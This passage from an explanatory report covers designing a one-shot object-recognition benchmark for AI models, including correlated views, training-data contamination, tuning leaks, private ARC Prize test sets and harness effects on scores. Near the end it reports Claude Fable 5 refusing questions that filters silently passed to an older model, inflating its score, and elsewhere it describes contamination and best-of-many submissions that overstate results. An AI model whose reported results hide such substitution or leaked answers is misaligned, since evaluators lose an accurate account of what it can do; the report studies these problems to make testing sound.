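It is tempting to photograph 20 pots from ten angles each and count 200 results. But if the reference image of one pot barely shows its spout, the observer may fail on all ten test images for the same reason. The effective number of independent results is

N × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of objects, m is the number of views of each, and ρ is the correlation between results on two views of the same object. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 photographs are worth only about 36 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of views of the 20 pots would be worth no more than 40.

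Lee and DiCarlo provide some evidence that difficulty depends on the objects. They estimated that repeating their experiment on learning from many views would rank the 64 pairs by difficulty in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.97). That correlation compares averages over thousands of answers, so it is not ρ. A rough estimate of ρ from the spread of their accuracies is only about 0.06, which would make 200 photographs of 20 objects worth about 130 independent ones.

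That estimate may be too low for a one-shot test of a model. Lee and DiCarlo's participants learned from changing views and sometimes guessed, both of which reduce the correlation between answers. In a one-shot test, every test image of a pot depends on the same reference. The designer should measure ρ in a pilot study or use one test image per pair in each condition.

The same problem affects confidence intervals. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the score varies. Each draw should take a whole pair with all its images, because drawing images separately would make the interval too narrow.

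### Leaks from training data

Even a well-designed test loses its value if the answers were in the training data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives COCO and Visual Genome as examples of popular image collections that researchers have used for both training and testing. Training on images from across the web can also expose a model to near-copies of test images.

Recent audits have found contamination in image benchmarks, though its effect on scores is often unclear. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that found contamination across twelve vision-language models and five general benchmarks. Xu, Wu and Ryu also audited medical benchmarks, partly by searching for close matches to test images among 1.85 million figures from medical papers.

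In SLAKE-En, a set of questions about medical images, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match according to one image encoder and 4.2% according to another. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter encoder and found similar views of different patients, with at most one possible copy. The search had detected a similar source of images rather than memorised test items. A benchmark of look-alike pots would have the same problem, since a close match in the training data might be a different pot.

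Another of their methods tests whether a model has learned the order of a benchmark's questions. A model that has never seen the questions should not assign them a higher probability in their published order than in a random one. All five models tested on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, assigned a higher probability to the published order, while BLIP-2, an older general model, did not. This is good evidence that the five models had seen the questions, but the copy was labelled as training data, so developers had little reason to exclude it.

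The other two methods found the same signs of contamination in BLIP-2 as in the medical models, although BLIP-2 could not plausibly have trained on the same medical questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that these methods are unreliable without such a comparison. A contamination test therefore needs a control model, just as a recognition test needs untransformed images.

Removing leaked material from the training data is also difficult. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that compares both the image and the text. Matching images alone would throw away legitimate new questions about old pictures, and matching text alone would flag standard questions that accompany thousands of unrelated pictures.

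The question in the pot trial is always the same, so such a filter could not use the text to detect overlap. For benchmarks of this kind, the filter compares only images and removes those with a similarity of at least 0.995. It would probably not remove a photograph of the same pot from another angle. The filter might therefore hold out the test images but not the objects in them, which is another reason to use objects that have never been pictured online.

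Information can also leak between a benchmark's own parts. If the public practice set contains one pot of a pair and the private test contains the other, a developer can learn how the two differ. All versions of one design should go into the same set. So should all photographs from one session, for the same reason that wildlife researchers split their photographs by date.

### Leaks from tuning

A model that receives only one reference image per object can still benefit from hundreds of labelled examples if its developers used them to choose the wording of the question or the settings. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this "tuned" few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. In "true" few-shot learning, developers must make every such choice using only the few examples the model receives.

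The researchers measured the difference on a test of factual knowledge. They gave each of nine language models five examples and had about 12 possible wordings for each type of fact. To choose a wording without extra data, they used cross-validation, in which the model predicted each example after seeing the other four.

Wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best wording, which earlier researchers would have found with extra labelled examples. Their improvement over an average wording was only 20 to 40% of the best wording's improvement. In about 27% of cases, the choice lowered accuracy by around 13% relative to an average one. Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, estimates that typical published results on this task were 3 to 5 points too high.

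These were language models from 2021 or earlier, so the figures do not apply directly to current image models. But the problem could be worse in a one-shot test, because cross-validation needs at least two examples.

Tuning is not always necessary. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) argued that their method, PET, did well without extra labelled examples because it combined several wordings of the prompt. It performed nearly as well as non-experts on 7 of 11 realistic text tasks. A benchmark designer can do the same by fixing several wordings of the question beforehand and averaging the results.

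Similar problems occur with images. According to *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, earlier work found that leading methods for adapting CLIP beat a simple linear classifier only when researchers tuned them for each task on a large labelled set. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) therefore compares methods without such a set. For one method, it uses the same setting on all datasets, the one that gave the best ImageNet results in the method's original paper. This is fair for the other datasets but gives the method some help on ImageNet.

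Another approach is to find extra images elsewhere. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses retrieved images to choose settings when there are no spare labelled images. This may be reasonable in practice, but anyone reporting the results should count the retrieved images as data the method used.

For the pot benchmark, the most practical rule is to publish a practice set of other pairs and let developers tune on it. Perez and colleagues would not call this true few-shot learning, because developers learn from many related tasks. But it suits the benchmark, which is meant to test whether a model can use one image of a new object after experience with others. Developers must fix all their settings before they receive a score on the private pairs.

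### Keeping the test private

ARC Prize divides its puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies that run the models. ARC Prize requires these companies to keep no data, but it accepts that some may still leak. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, the semi-private and private sets each contain 120 puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

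Keeping a test set private can prevent a model from being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. A designer who uses one private set for every model faces the same choice between leaving a model unscored and risking a leak. Reserving some pairs for a single use would avoid that choice.

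Comparing public and private scores can reveal a leak, but only if the two sets are equally difficult. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that many language models do much worse on ARC's semi-private puzzles than on its public ones, and suggests contamination as the likely cause. But ARC Prize describes the first version's public puzzles as easier, which could explain part of the drop. The second version's sets are more closely matched in difficulty, and ARC Prize accepts a submission only if its scores on the two are within 3 points of each other. With the pots, the designer can match the sets by assigning pairs to them at random.

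Scores also leak information about the test pairs. At an accuracy of 80% on 196 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about 3 points. A developer who submitted 20 equally good versions and reported the best score would gain about 5 points if the versions' errors were unrelated. Versions of one model tend to make the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a limit on submissions is still worthwhile.

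ARC Prize releases a new version of its test about once a year. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes an image benchmark that changes continuously. New objects reduce the effect of leaks but make scores from different years harder to compare. To make comparison easier, the designer can run some older models on each new edition and publish the old pairs after retiring them.

### What to report

The main result should be a robustness gap for each kind of change at each strength, along with the raw and chance-corrected accuracies behind it. Results should be reported separately for easy and difficult distractors, and for rendered and real objects.

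Simple baselines show how much of a score requires recognition. One baseline can choose the pot whose average colour is closest to the reference's, another can compare raw pixels, and a third can compare outlines. If any of them does well after a change, the test contains a cue that the designer missed. Comparing a larger vision-language model with an image encoder that picks the nearest embedding shows how much the larger model adds.

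*Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) compared vision-language models, such as Gemini Flash 2.0, with a standard classifier trained on fixed embeddings, using 164 two-way tasks with photographs from nature. The vision-language models improved quickly with one to three labelled examples but levelled off after 10 to 30. With ten or more examples, the classifier beat them. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that the better approach can depend on the number of examples. The pot benchmark should therefore report scores for one, three and ten reference images separately.

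### The setup is part of the result

A harness is the software that presents a test to a model. It controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses, and the best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI features that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The table gives some of ARC Prize's published scores, by the amount of reasoning the model was set to do.

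| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with no reasoning and the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. On these games, how the harness handled memory mattered more than the reasoning setting. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

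An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same kinds of feature. OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its general point.

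Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer using those features would get. But it is a mistake to compare one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports did this when they compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%.

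The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every user if the report states the settings and the cost. By these criteria, a model in the pot trial could use an ordinary zoom tool, but not a program written to cut out each pot and turn it upright.

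The pot trial is much shorter than a game, so keeping earlier reasoning would probably matter less. Its score is more likely to depend on whether the harness shrinks the images, keeps the reference image available and lets the model crop or rotate images. The designer should run every model with the same harness and no tools, and report results from any other setup separately.

The designer also has to report which model answered. In some tests of Claude Fable 5, safety filters passed questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and at least one harness recorded the switch only in a separate log. On one science test, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the older model's answers included and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Photographs of pots should rarely trigger such a filter, but photographs of faces might, so the designer should publish the number of refusals alongside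 the score.
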